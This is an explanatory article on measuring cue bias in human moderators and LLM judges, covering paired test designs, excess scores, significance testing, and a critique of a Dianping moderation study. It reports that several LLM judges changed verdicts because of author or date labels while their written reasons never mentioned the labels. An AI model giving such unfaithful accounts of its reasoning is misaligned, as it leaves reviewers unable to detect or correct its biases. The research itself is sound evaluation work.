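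To measure the effect of the owner's citation, the tester compares the version containing it with the version in which the owner adds the neutral sentence. Comparing the neutral version with the original shows how much adding any sentence affects the judgment. The swapped version needs to be compared only with the original and a second judgment of the original. A moderator who favors the first statement may respond to a citation there but overlook the same citation in the second statement, so if there are enough moderators, the tester can show all seven wordings in both orders, for a total of 14 versions.

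## Running the test and scoring the verdicts

People and models need different arrangements for judging the paired versions. A person who has ruled on the bakery dispute will probably remember it when it comes back with one more sentence. They may guess what the test is about, or repeat their first verdict to seem consistent. Each person should therefore see only one version of any dispute, though they can judge many disputes, some with a citation and some without. A computer should choose the version at random for each person. If early volunteers all got the citation and late ones all got the neutral sentence, any difference between the two groups would look like an effect of the citation.

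The same language model can judge every version of a case if the tester starts a new conversation each time, because the model then has no memory of earlier cases. The rest of the request, including its layout, has to stay the same. When Lukassen and colleagues gave typed decision models the same text in different layouts, the layout alone changed about 5% of verdicts.

The tester can count flips when the same moderator judges both versions. That count is misleading when different people judge them, because two people often disagree about the same text. Suppose half of all readers back the owner when his statement has the neutral sentence, and 60% do when it has the citation. Two readers of the neutral version will disagree half the time, and so will a reader of the neutral version and a reader of the cited one, even though the citation has raised the owner's support by 10 points. For people,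 the tester should instead compare the share of verdicts each side receives in each version.

The choice also affects how many cases the test needs. With separate groups of people, a tester needs about 385 verdicts per version, or 770 in total, for an 80% chance of detecting that rise from 50% to 60% at the usual 5% significance level. If a model judges both versions and 20% of its verdicts flip, the tester needs only about 155 disputes, because each dispute serves as its own comparison. Both figures assume independent verdicts. Forty verdicts from one volunteer provide less information than one verdict each from forty volunteers, and 770 verdicts on the bakery dispute alone would show only the citation's effect in that dispute.

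### Robustness, consistency and excess

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, introduced CALM, short for Comprehensive Assessment of Language Model Judge Biases. It covers twelve biases, most of which it tests by having a model choose between two answers to a question. The model judges the original pair once. It then judges the pair twice more, once unchanged and once with a perturbation such as an invented citation or a note about an author's identity. This gives two rates:

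- Robustness rate: RR = (verdicts that stay the same after the perturbation) ÷ (all cases)
- Consistency rate: CR = (verdicts that stay the same when the model judges the original again) ÷ (all cases)

The second rate is needed because language models usually pick their words partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how much, and Ye and colleagues set it to 0.7, which leaves considerable room for chance. In their results, GPT-4-Turbo changed 14.5% of its verdicts when a note identified one answer's author, which doesn't by itself show prejudice, because it changed 14.4% when nothing was different. ChatGPT changed 32.1% with the note and only 9.4% without it. The comparison is rough because the identity test used 150 items and the consistency rate came from the full set of 439.

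Lukassen and colleagues reran nine of the twelve biases on eight typed decision models and seven LLM judges. They left out the other three, which concern a judge's own reasoning or answers, because typed decision models write neither. They added three tests: the neutral note, citations on the better answer, and padding on the better answer. Each model judged 13,251 perturbed prompts once and 972 original prompts twice, for a total of 15,195 requests. The typed decision models did this in three layouts. Two of the LLM judges, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, were from the CALM generation, and the other five were 2026 models.

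Their main measure is the excess, the share of verdicts that the perturbation changes beyond the share that changes on a repeat:

E = (1 − RR) − (1 − CR) = CR − RR

On the real user questions in the set, six of the eight typed decision models repeated more than 99.7% of their verdicts. Of the other two, Jev repeated 98.2% and Solar Decide 90.5%. The 2026 LLM judges ranged from 90.7% for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 98.2% for GPT-6.1 Sol. Even at temperature zero, GPT-4o changed almost 5% of its verdicts.

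These differences can reverse a comparison. The median typed decision model looks better than the median 2026 LLM judge in eight of eleven tests when scored by the robustness rate, but in three when scored by the excess. The LLM judges change more verdicts at random, and the robustness rate counts those changes as bias.

### A worked score

Suppose a model judges 100 disputes in which one party's statement, chosen at random in each dispute, ends with the neutral sentence. The model then judges the same texts a second time, and a third time with a citation in place of the neutral sentence. In the second round, 96 verdicts match those from the first, compared with 80 in the round with the citation.

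The excess is 0.96 − 0.80 = 0.16, or 16 points. The neutral sentence was there from the start, so the score does not include the effect on the model of simply having an extra sentence.

The excess measures the size of the effect but not which party benefits. For that, the tester has to sort the flips:

| First verdict, with the neutral sentence | With the citation, backs the citing party | With the citation, backs the other party |
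|---|---:|---:|
| For the citing party | 45 | 5 |
| For the other party | 15 | 35 |

Of the 20 flips, 15 went to the party with the citation and 5 went away from it. Support for that party rose from 50 disputes to 60, a net shift of 10 points. If the citation had no effect, flips in the two directions would be equally likely, and an exact sign test gives a probability of about 0.04 for a split at least as uneven as 15 to 5.

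A report needs both numbers. If the flips had split 10 to 10, the net shift would have been zero, and a tester who looked only at total support would have missed that one verdict in five had changed. When Lukassen and colleagues swapped the order of the answers, Perplexity Decider changed 8 verdicts per 100 beyond chance, yet neither position gained overall. Flips that cancel out would still make individual verdicts on a platform arbitrary. A 15-to-5 split would also give merchants a reason to add citations, but you could not tell the two cases apart from the excess alone.

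The excess can understate how often a cue changes a verdict. With only two possible verdicts, a cue may push the model one way and chance may push it back, so the tester sees no change. Let q be the share of verdicts the cue changes and r the share that chance changes. If the two act independently,

E = q(1 − 2r)

In the worked example r is 0.04, so q is 0.16 ÷ 0.92, or about 17 points, compared with an excess of 16. The excess understates the effect by more when the moderator is erratic. If chance changes 10% of verdicts and the cue 20%, the excess is again 16 points, 4 below the true effect. Lukassen and colleagues show that the excess can't overstate the effect on average, even without independence, provided chance changes verdicts equally often on both versions. This condition might not hold if an added sentence confuses the moderator and makes every verdict less stable. The edit would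 still have affected the verdicts, but not because the moderator prefers citations, and the flips would tend to go both ways.

A version with real evidence needs the opposite score, because there the error is failing to change. Lukassen and colleagues scored one test in this way, after a language model had rewritten the better answer with nonsensical reasoning:

E = RR − (1 − CR) = RR + CR − 1

Suppose the moderator decides 100 disputes like the bakery's for the customer, and the owner then adds a scan of the order form to each. If 10 verdicts still favor the customer and the consistency rate is 0.96, the score is 0.10 + 0.96 − 1 = 0.06, so the moderator overlooks the evidence in about 6 cases per 100.

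Some requests produce no verdict. Claude Haiku 5.5 gave none in about 2% of cases, mostly because it refused role-play items with sexual content. Typed decision models sometimes gave each option exactly 50%. Three of these models always returned the first option in a tie, which would have looked like a preference for whichever answer came first, so Lukassen and colleagues excluded ties. Excluding ties is reasonable when they are rare, but a cue that moves a moderator from a clear verdict to indecision has still had an effect. The tester should report the number of missing verdicts for each version.

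Where a moderator gives a probability or a confidence rating, the tester can also measure shifts too small to flip the verdict. The mean shift is the average change in the probability of the party with the cue. The tester compares it with the change on a plain repeat, which was 0.003 for the median typed decision model but about 0.10 for Solar Decide. In four of the tests, the median model kept its verdict while its probability moved by more than 0.10 on 19–24% of prompts, about as many as it flipped on. Across most tests, 30% of verdicts given with a probability below 0.6 flipped, compared with 3% of those above 0.9. A platform that sends low-confidence verdicts to a second reviewer would therefore catch many of the affected cases.

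### Chance, margins and many tests

The sign test above concerns direction. To test the size of the excess, Lukassen and colleagues used a permutation test. If the citation does nothing, judging the cited version is just another reading of the same dispute, so it should not matter which verdict the tester calls "repeat" and which "cited". A computer tosses a coin for each dispute to decide whether to exchange these two labels, recalculates the excess, and does this 10,000 times. The p-value is

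p = (1 + shuffles with an excess at least as large, in either direction) ÷ (10,000 + 1)

In the worked example, p is about 0.002 if none of the four disputes whose verdicts changed on the second reading are among the 20 whose verdicts changed with the citation. When an original has several perturbed versions, the computer pools their verdicts with the repeat verdict and picks one to treat as the repeat.

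A small p-value can come from a small effect, because a model that almost never changes its verdict by chance will produce a significant result after a handful of flips. Lukassen and colleagues ran the permutation test on 88 combinations of a typed decision model and a bias, and 81 were significant. They called a result a bias only if the whole 95% confidence interval for the excess was above 5 points, which reduced the number to 43. To get the interval, a computer draws items at random with replacement, recalculates the excess, and repeats this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. In the worked example, the interval runs from about 7 to 25 points, so the excess passes. The same method gives an interval of roughly 1 to 19 points for the net shift of 10 points, which fails because the lower end is below 5.

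The 5-point margin is a judgment about how large a bias must be to matter, as Lukassen and colleagues acknowledge. They would have counted 65 biases with a 2-point margin and 30 with a 10-point margin. A platform that decides hundreds of thousands of disputes a year might reasonably want the smaller margin. It should choose the margin before it sees the results, so that it can't pick whichever one makes the moderator look acceptable.

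If an interval includes the margin, the result is unclear. Solar Decide had the fewest confirmed biases of the eight typed decision models, but seven of its twelve tests were unclear because its random changes widened the intervals. A moderator that is too erratic to test should not get credit for fairness. Testing more disputes would narrow the intervals but would not make the moderator more consistent.

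Testing more cues raises the chance of a false alarm. If a tester tries 20 cues that have no effect, each has a 5% chance of appearing significant, and the chance that at least one will is about 64%. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false alarms among the results declared significant. Suppose a test of five cues gives these p-values, from smallest to largest: 0.002, 0.018, 0.028, 0.041 and 0.30. The tester compares them in order with 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, finds the last p-value below its threshold, and declares that result and all those before it significant. Here, those are the first three. The fourth p-value, which is the same as the sign test's in the worked example, would be significant on its own but is not as one of these five.

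A significant result for one group of moderators and a nonsignificant result for another do not show that the groups differ, though they are often read that way. Suppose a second model judges the same 100 disputes, and its 20 flips split 14 to 6. The sign test gives p = 0.12, so the citation's effect is significant for the first model but not for the second. But the net shifts are 10 points and 8, and if the results are independent, the interval for the difference runs from about −10 to +14, which gives no reason to think that the models differ.

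To find out whether two judges differ, the tester has to test the difference itself. Lukassen and colleagues did this by randomly swapping the two judges' answers within each item and checking how often the swaps produced a gap as large as the real one. To compare two groups of people, the tester can shuffle who belongs to which group. Claims that experts resist a cue and novices do not, or that a bias has disappeared since last year's model, also require a test of the difference.

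### A shifted threshold or weaker discrimination

All the scores so far compare two verdicts, without requiring a correct answer. If the tester does know who was right, signal detection theory can show how a cue impairs a moderator's judgment, because it measures separately how well the moderator distinguishes good cases from bad ones and how readily it says yes.

Imagine 200 disputes, in half of which the party who may add a citation is right. The figures show how often a moderator backs that party:

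| | When the party is right | When the party is wrong | d′ | c |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No citation | 70% | 30% | 1.05 | 0 |
| Citation lowers the threshold | 80% | 42% | 1.04 | −0.32 |
| Citation weakens discrimination | 60% | 40% | 0.51 | 0 |

The measure d′ ("d-prime") is the ability to tell the two kinds of case apart, and higher is better. The criterion c is the threshold for saying yes, and a lower value means the moderator backs the party more readily. The formulas use z, which converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% about 1:

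d′ = z(share of wrong cases rejected) − z(share of right cases rejected)

c = ½ × [z(share of wrong cases rejected) + z(share of right cases rejected)]

In the second row, the citing party gains whether or not it deserves to. In the third, it gains nothing overall, but the moderator makes more mistakes in both directions. A moderator whose threshold has shifted, as in the second row, could compensate by asking for more proof whenever a party cites something. Changing the threshold won't fix the problem in the third row, because the moderator has become less able to tell who is right.

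Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, used this analysis on 14 multimodal models. The models saw a picture, a question and a proposed answer, and had to accept or reject the answer. Of the proposed answers, 96 were wrong and 84 were correct. Each appeared both alone and with an explanation in its favor, which could be a plain justification, a step-by-step chain of reasoning, or an argument using one of 41 persuasion techniques.

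With no explanation, the judges rejected 42.4% of the wrong answers on average. With a plain justification they rejected 29.7%, and the other two kinds of explanation had about the same effect. Their rejection rate for correct answers also fell, from 23.3% to 12.6%. Using these averages in the formulas, the criterion drops from about −0.46 to −0.84, and d′ rises from 0.54 to 0.61. Cai and colleagues calculated the changes for each judge separately and found that the criterion shifted by an average of −0.39 to −0.45, depending on the explanation, with no clear average change in d′. Twelve of the 14 judges moved towards acceptance.

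Overall accuracy fell by less than 2 points, from 58.3% to between 56.4% and 56.7%, because the judges accepted more correct answers as well as more wrong ones. Someone who relied on the judges to catch errors would have noticed a larger change, since rejections of wrong answers fell by 12.5 to 13.8 points.

The controls suggest that the judges responded to what the explanations claimed. Empty text in the form of an explanation made them slightly stricter, and an explanation borrowed from another question made them much stricter. A plausible explanation therefore has some content that a judge could check against the picture, but the judges often failed to check it. They accepted 36–39% of the answers they had called "definitely incorrect" once a plausible explanation was added, compared with 10% when the empty text was added.

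The result for d′ is an average over judges, and d′ rose for about half of them and fell for the rest, so a platform would still have to check its own moderator. The platform would also need disputes with known outcomes, which are scarce.

### Why moderators' reasons are not enough

Asking moderators why they decided as they did, and looking for the cue in their answers, would be much easier but only works sometimes. Ye and colleagues give an example in which a model gave a citation as its reason for preferring an answer, although the citation was fake. They call this an explicit bias. In another of their examples, a model scored answers higher when it was told that someone had refined them, but never mentioned the refinement.

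Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, measured how common such silence is. They gave GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Flash 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories. They labelled the texts in each pair, for example dating one 1950 and the other 2025, or attributing one to an expert and the other to an unknown source, and then swapped the labels. GPT-4o chose the first factual answer 72% of the time when it had the 2025 label and 42% when it had the 1950 label, a shift of 30 points. The shift was 18 points for "expert" against "unknown source". Swapping the dates shifted Gemini-2.5-Flash's choices by 16 points for the factual answers and 4 for the stories. Neither model mentioned a label in its reasons in any condition, and both wrote about clarity, fluency and completeness instead.

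The follow-up, *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), tested six models and added labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. The results below are for two of the labels on story pairs. A mention means the model referred to the label in its reasons.

| Model | Shift to "2025" over "1950" (points) | Mentions date | Shift to "educated" over "uneducated" (points) | Mentions education |
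|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 0% | 8 | 1.5% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 9 | 1% | 19 | 3% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 31 | 0% | 35 | 6.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 29 | 5% | 74 | 13% |
| Claude-3-Haiku | 71 | 0% | 65 | 1.5% |
| Llama3-70B | 14 | 0% | 46 | 5.5% |

Both papers define their "verdict shift rate" as the proportion of verdicts that flip when the labels swap, but calculate it as a difference in how often the model picks the first text. This gives a net shift, like the 10 points in the worked example, so the true number of flips may be higher. Neither paper reports repeated readings or confidence intervals, so with 100 pairs per condition, shifts of a few points could easily be chance. Gender labels moved verdicts by 6 points at most, in no consistent direction. The two papers also give identical date results for GPT-4o, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

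The large shifts are harder to dismiss. A net shift of 71 points means that at least 71 of Claude-3-Haiku's 100 verdicts depended on which story had the newer date, yet its explanations never mentioned the dates. A reviewer reading those explanations would have found nothing wrong. The instructions may have contributed to the omission, since they asked only for a brief explanation of why the chosen text was better, which invites comments on the text.

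On the factual questions, two models mentioned such details more often. Gemma-3-27B mentioned the date in 46% of its reasons and Qwen3-235B in 57%, and for education the figures were 58% and 76%. The date still shifted their verdicts by 37 and 32 points. Both models also mentioned the author's ethnicity, in 25% and 46% of their reasons, but it barely moved their verdicts, so a mention does not prove influence. In an example from Lukassen and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5.5 notes that a majority supposedly prefers one answer, dismisses this as irrelevant, and chooses the other.

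All six models in the follow-up date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may give better explanations of their verdicts. A tester can check this by recording the reasons alongside the verdicts, but should calculate the excess and the net shift from the verdicts alone. Typed decision models give no reasons, so only their verdicts can be scored.

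## A worked test: consumer and merchant disputes on Dianping

Li and colleagues tested human moderators with paired versions of real disputes, and gave half of them advice that supposedly came from an AI. Several small additions seemed to move verdicts toward the merchant. The evidence is fairly strong for threats and offers of compensation, but weaker for citations, claimed consensus and order. It does not show that AI advice created a new bias.

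The Chinese company Meituan and the National Natural Science Foundation of China funded the work. Three of the ten authors work at Meituan, including one of the three corresponding authors. Meituan runs a consumer platform and so has an interest in whether AI advice improves moderation, which makes an independent repeat valuable.

### Disputes and cues

In Dianping's "Public Review" feature, users vote on disputes between consumers and merchants and give their reasons. Li and colleagues collected about 60,000 of these disputes and kept the five largest topics (food, beauty, entertainment, sports and hotels). From each topic they chose ten disputes in which the crowd had backed the consumer and ten in which it had backed the merchant, for a total of 100. They did not select for close votes, so some disputes may have been too one-sided for a cue to matter.

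To classify the cues, they used the "bases of social power", a theory by the social psychologists French and Raven about where one person's influence over another comes from. It has six bases:

- Legitimate power comes from a position or role.
- Coercive power comes from the ability to punish.
- Reward power comes from the ability to grant or withhold benefits.
- Expert power comes from knowledge and skill.
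- Referent power comes from respect or admiration.
- Informational power comes from control over information that others need.

Three of the researchers looked for expressions of these powers in 25 of the disputes, found 38, and merged them into ten. On another 25 disputes, the three coders agreed well (Fleiss's kappa was 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

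The researchers then edited each dispute to add or change one cue at a time. Their printed example involves a different bakery from the one in the earlier examples. A customer complains that a fashionable new bakery limits how many customers can be inside, makes them pay separately and seems to buy fake reviews. The bakery replies that the opening drew more people than expected and that separate payments gave customers bigger discounts.

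| Base of power | Cue | Edit in the printed example |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | Rule claim | The customer writes that the price breaks the "Merchant Pricing Guidelines" |
| Legitimate | Authority citation | The bakery points to "the rules" with an empty link |
| Coercive | Threat | The customer promises to call the bakery out online |
| Reward | Compensation | The bakery mentions free snacks and small gifts for people who could not get in |
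| Expert | Expert terms | The bakery describes its queue in technical language |
| Referent | Claimed consensus | The customer writes that a bunch of friends have complained too |
| Informational | Statement order | The bakery's reply appears before the complaint |
| Informational | Tone | The bakery's reply becomes more apologetic |
| Informational | Comparison | The customer praises the bread and prices next door |
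| Informational | Extra length | The customer mentions that the elevator was out of service |

The theory helps organize the list but predicts little about the results. French and Raven described how one person gets another to comply, whereas the disputants here are trying to persuade a third party. Some items also fit their categories loosely. Claimed consensus, for example, appeals more to how many people agree than to admiration.

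Each cue except order appears once in the consumer's statement and once in the merchant's. Every dispute therefore has 19 edited versions, for a total of 2,000 texts including the originals.

The edits were supposed to preserve the core facts, but some add new ones. For example, they mention that the bakery gave free snacks to people waiting outside, or that friends have complained, which makes those friends potential witnesses. The researchers also found the ten cues in these same 100 disputes, so many originals presumably already contained a rule claim or a threat. An edit may have less effect when it adds a second cue of the same kind.

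### Moderators and their advice

The 50 participants had an average age of 26, and 60% had a master's degree or higher. They did not need experience as moderators, but almost all had used platforms like Dianping for more than two years. Li and colleagues randomly assigned 25 of them to judge alone and 25 to judge with advice. Each person judged 70 disputes within a week and saw only one version of any dispute. They answered on a five-point scale from "extremely support the merchant" to "extremely support the consumer", with "neutral" in the middle. Afterwards, the researchers interviewed 15 participants for about half an hour each.

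Three of the researchers, not an AI, wrote the advice by combining the crowd's verdict on each original dispute with the clearest and least emotional reasons crowd members had given for it. Experimenters call this a Wizard of Oz design, because people believe they are dealing with a machine while humans do its work. It prevents differences between AI models from affecting the results. The recommended verdict stayed the same in every version of a dispute, so the cues could not influence it.

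The program chose at random whether the reasons supported the party that the crowd had favored, criticized the other party, or did some of both.

### Movement toward the merchant

The table gives the results for each cue. The effect size is the average change in a dispute's verdict divided by the standard deviation of those changes. Multiplying the effect size by the standard deviation gives the average shift in points on the answer scale, if the published standard deviations are those of the changes. Positive numbers mean verdicts moved toward the merchant on average.

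| Cue | No advice: shift | Effect size | p | With advice: shift | Effect size | p |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Rule claim | 0.28 | 0.237 | 0.025 | 0.46 | 0.521 | <0.001 |
| Authority citation | 0.26 | 0.194 | 0.061 | 0.30 | 0.309 | 0.003 |
| Threat | 0.52 | 0.461 | <0.001 | 0.22 | 0.205 | 0.047 |
| Compensation | 0.50 | 0.380 | <0.001 | 0.36 | 0.358 | 0.001 |
| Expert terms | 0.27 | 0.243 | 0.021 | 0.13 | 0.125 | 0.220 |
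| Claimed consensus | 0.24 | 0.192 | 0.061 | 0.10 | 0.104 | 0.305 |
| Statement order | 0.29 | 0.225 | 0.053 | 0.06 | 0.054 | 0.629 |
| Tone | 0.16 | 0.130 | 0.228 | 0.12 | 0.119 | 0.238 |
| Comparison | 0.05 | 0.039 | 0.707 | 0.16 | 0.160 | 0.118 |
| Extra length | 0.35 | 0.268 | 0.011 | 0.25 | 0.248 | 0.012 |

These figures come from the appendix of *Power Echoes* because the main text has misprints. The main text gives t = 4.375 for threats without advice and repeats that value for rule claims and citations with advice, where the appendix has 5.077 and 3.08. The appendix also has smaller errors, such as an effect size for compensation with advice that does not quite match the t value.

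Without advice, five cues moved verdicts significantly toward the merchant: rule claims, threats, compensation, expert terms and extra length. Compensation produced the largest change in the raw answers, raising the share choosing "support the merchant" by 15.5 percentage points. The effects of authority citation, claimed consensus and statement order fell just short of significance.

In the interviews, moderators described reading the same cue differently depending on who used it. One thought consumers' threats were mostly emotional and hard to carry out, while merchants' threats seemed normal or official. Others saw a merchant's offer of compensation as a sign of sincerity but a consumer's request for a discount as an unreasonable demand. They found technical terms persuasive when merchants used them but suspected consumers of using them for effect. Some moderators said rules seemed reasonable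 and verifiable, though the comments do not show that anyone checked one.

These comments may describe what moderators noticed more accurately than what influenced them, but they suggest that some of the edits changed more than surface cues. Li and colleagues define support as finding a party more reasonable or credible. A merchant who offers a refund may well be behaving more reasonably, and a consumer who threatens bad publicity may be less credible. Compensation and threats had the two largest effects without advice, and they are among the cues that most change what the parties did or intend to do. Calling these effects biases assumes that a moderator should have ignored that conduct.

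### What the scores leave out

The tests appear to combine the versions in which the merchant has the cue with those in which the consumer has it. Each test has at most about 100 pairs, one for each dispute, and measures movement toward the merchant. The effect of a cue that helps whoever uses it would then cancel out. Suppose a citation moves verdicts by 0.4 points toward the party that adds it. Half the citations would shift verdicts by +0.4 and the other half by −0.4, so the average would be zero despite the moderators' strong bias toward citations.

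The separate results for each party do not settle whether this happened. With advice, a citation in the merchant's statement raised the share of "extremely support the merchant" answers by 3.2 percentage points and "support the merchant" by 1.0. A citation in the consumer's statement raised "support the consumer" by 3.3. Li and colleagues conclude that moderators tend to trust the party with the citation. But when they combined the two versions, "support the merchant" rose by 3.0 points. If moderators read both versions about equally often, a citation in the consumer's statement must have raised "support the merchant" by about 5 points, more than it raised "support the consumer".

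The test also had no neutral sentence for comparison. The closest substitute is the extra-length version, which adds vague or irrelevant text. Without advice, irrelevant text had a larger effect (0.268) than a citation (0.194). With advice, the citation had the larger effect, but only by about 0.05 points on the answer scale. The citation effect could therefore be largely due to the added words.

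Even the irrelevant text was not entirely neutral. A customer who complains about an elevator in a dispute over bread may seem hard to please. Interviewees called long consumer statements "irrelevant", "emotional" or "exaggerated", but were more likely to see a merchant's long statement as detailed and explanatory.

All ten tests in a group also use the same original verdicts for comparison. If those verdicts happened to be 0.1 points too favorable to consumers, every cue would seem to help merchants by an extra 0.1. This may partly explain why all 20 results in the table are positive, including those for cues with no obvious reason to help merchants. The unadvised moderators gave 224 verdicts on original disputes, or about two per dispute. For most cues, they gave about 160 verdicts across 200 edited versions. The change in any one dispute therefore often depends on two or three people,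 who may just have disagreed with each other.

The results for threats with advice show how fragile the smaller effects are. "Extremely support the merchant" rose by 5.4 percentage points and "extremely support the consumer" by 2.7, while "support the merchant" fell by 3.6 and "neutral" by 4.5. These changes almost cancel out, whether one scores all five answers or merges them into three. Yet the paired test gives a shift of about 0.2 toward the merchant (p = 0.047). The difference may arise because the paired test uses only disputes that moderators read in both versions and weights them equally. A result that depends so much on the weighting is weak evidence of bias.

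### Correcting for ten tests

Ten tests in each group require some correction for false alarms. Holm's method is the stricter of two common choices because it limits the chance of even one false alarm. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 ÷ 10, the next with 0.05 ÷ 9, and so on, and stops at the first failure. In the group without advice, threats and compensation pass easily. Extra length is next and fails, because its p-value of 0.011 is above 0.05 ÷ 8, or about 0.006, so only two of the five effects remain.

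The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which tolerates a small share of false alarms, barely keeps all five. The fifth-smallest p-value, for rule claims, is just below its threshold of 0.025, though it rounds to the same number. Because rule claims pass, the procedure also keeps expert terms, even though their p-value of 0.021 is above their own threshold of 0.020. If the p-value for rule claims had been 0.026, the procedure would have dropped both and kept the other three.

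When moderators have advice, the effects of rule claims, compensation and authority citation remain significant under Holm's method. Extra length is also significant under Benjamini–Hochberg, but threats are not significant under either method. The effect of citations on advised moderators is therefore hard to dismiss as one chance result among ten, but it is still hard to interpret because the neutral sentence is missing and the original verdicts are shared.

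The near misses without advice do not show that moderators resist those cues, because the study had too few pairs to detect small effects reliably. Li and colleagues planned for an effect size of 0.50, which 54 pairs would detect 95% of the time. With 96 pairs, a true effect of 0.2, about the size they found for citations and claimed consensus, would be detected only about 50% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 200 pairs. The test of statement order had only about 76 pairs because it used one edited version per dispute. With 96 pairs, the effect size found for order would have given a p-value of about 0.03.

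Splitting the moderators by age and gender leaves even smaller groups. Citations had a significant effect on older moderators (p = 0.043) but not on younger ones (p = 0.422), and on men (p = 0.030) but not on women (p = 0.392). Li and colleagues suggest that older people are more sensitive to authority, and that men focus more on authority and expertise. But the two splits involve 40 tests, of which about two would come out significant by chance alone, and the study didn't test whether the shifts differed between groups. A rough calculation from the published figures gives p of about 0.3 for the difference between the age groups' shifts. The study also counted moderators as "older" from around age 26.

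### Whether AI advice added a bias

Li and colleagues conclude that AI advice reduced or removed most biases but introduced one for authority citation and amplified the one for rule claims. They infer that advice introduced the citation bias because the effect was significant with advice (p = 0.003) and nonsignificant without it (p = 0.061). *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* calls this kind of inference very common but incorrect, because it does not compare the two effects directly.

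The shifts were almost the same size, at 0.26 points without advice and 0.30 with it. The main difference was how much the changes varied from one dispute to another. Their standard deviation was 1.346 without advice and 0.972 with it, probably because everyone who judged a dispute with advice saw the same recommended verdict. Less variation makes a shift easier to detect, so with the smaller standard deviation, the shift without advice would also have been significant, at about p = 0.01.

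Another table in the appendix compares the two groups directly and shows no significant difference in their verdicts on disputes with citations (p = 0.916) or rule claims (p = 0.602). For rule claims, the share of verdicts supporting the merchant was 8.3 percentage points higher among advised verdicts, and the share of neutral verdicts was 8.5 points lower. The claim of amplification is based on these differences, but they could easily be due to chance.

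The right test would compare how far each group moved from its verdicts on the original disputes, but this comparison still uses only the verdicts on the edited ones. If advised moderators had started out more favorable to consumers, they would have shifted further to reach the same final verdict. The comparison is unlikely to have missed a large difference of this kind, since the groups also gave similar verdicts on the originals (p = 0.654), but the study never tests the difference between the shifts.

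The published figures allow a rough version of the missing test, if the two groups' errors are independent:

| Cue | Change in the shift with advice (points) | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Authority citation | +0.04 | −0.29 to +0.37 |
| Rule claim | +0.18 | −0.12 to +0.48 |
| Threat | −0.30 | −0.61 to +0.01 |

None of the three clearly differs from zero. Advice may have strengthened the effect of rule claims, but the data are also compatible with no change or a slight weakening. There is almost no sign of a difference for citations.

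The claim that advice reduced most biases has the same weakness. Seven of the ten shifts were smaller with advice, and the average fell from 0.29 points to 0.22. But because all ten comparisons in a group use the same original verdicts, a chance difference in those verdicts could have lowered several shifts at once. In the direct comparison of verdicts, only those for threats differed significantly (p = 0.014), and that difference would not remain significant after either correction for ten tests.

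The interviews give a reason to keep looking for an effect on citations. One moderator who received advice trusted citations more "given the verification by AI", even when the link did not open. The citations had not been verified, because the researchers built the advice from comments on the original disputes before they added the empty links. Li and colleagues call this a "legitimizing" effect, in which moderators treat advice as proof that someone has checked a claim. The effect is plausible, but one person's comment cannot show how common it is. A platform could create the same misunderstanding by putting any automated summary next to a dispute.

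### Advice or the AI label

Even a clear difference between the groups would not show that the AI label caused it, because the advised moderators also read a recommended verdict and a carefully chosen reason. Either might change their judgment, whoever wrote it. To isolate the label's effect, the experiment needed a third group that received the same advice with no mention of AI.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) made such a comparison in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*. They asked 410 crowdworkers to label themes in excerpts from community conversations, and showed some of them labels suggested by a language model. In the main experiment, one group saw GPT-4's suggestions as "Suggested tags", another saw them as "Suggested tags from AI", and a third saw them already highlighted. Without suggestions, 40% of the labels that GPT-4 would have suggested were chosen by a majority of the workers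 who read the excerpt. With suggestions, the figure was 81–87%, depending on the presentation. The AI label made no notable difference to how helpful workers found the suggestions.

On this evidence, the suggestions mattered far more than the label. They also made people's choices more alike. All five readers of an excerpt agreed on 8% of GPT-4's labels without help, and on 38% when the labels were already highlighted. Advised moderators on Dianping also varied less. But choosing themes is a different task from deciding who is right, and Schroeder and colleagues deliberately chose an ambiguous task, where accepting a plausible suggestion does little harm.

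Professional judges seem harder to sway. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review research on risk scores, which estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend or miss a court date. They conclude that the scores have had at most modest effects on judges' decisions and find no sign of over-reliance. In the first randomized field trial, with 1,891 cases, judges who saw a score followed its recommendation 70% of the time but made about as many errors as judges who did not. Several other studies found that judges often overrule the scores, and one found that the scores' influence declined over time.

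Most risk scores come from simple statistical formulas and predict what a defendant will do, whereas the advice on Dianping argues for one side. Volunteers may find a well-written argument for the merchant harder to set aside than judges find a number. The difference could also come from the judges' training or the higher stakes of bail decisions.

Advice that cites sources can improve decisions when the reader can open those sources. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, built an assistant to help courts review requests to rule against a party who never responded. The system compares each case with a list of legal requirements and cites documents for its recommendations. On requirements that took a lot of searching, it reduced reviewers' errors by up to 62% and their time by up to 34%, depending on the requirement. Moderators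 on Dianping had no such way to check the advice they were given, and the link in the dispute was empty.

### Criticism of the other side

The form of the advice may also matter. When it criticized the party that the crowd had rejected, support moved toward consumers (p = 0.008). "Support the consumer" rose by 7.2 percentage points, and "support the merchant" fell by 9.1. Advice that only defended the favored party, or that mixed defense with criticism, had no significant effect. Interviewees said that criticism exposed faults in the logic and made them think from the opposite point of view. They found the supporting reasons too close to their own thoughts and the mixed advice too long.

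The published effect size of 0.514 is probably a mistake, since the t value and the number of disputes give about 0.28. According to the chart's caption, the comparison is between original and edited disputes, so it may reflect the cues as well as the criticism. Li and colleagues suggest that criticism helps the weaker party by exposing flaws in the other side's case. But the crowd had backed the merchant in half of the disputes, where the advice would have criticized the consumer, so this explanation can only apply to the other half. Separate results for the two halves would show whether criticism helps consumers or whichever side the advice favors.

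### Power as the explanation

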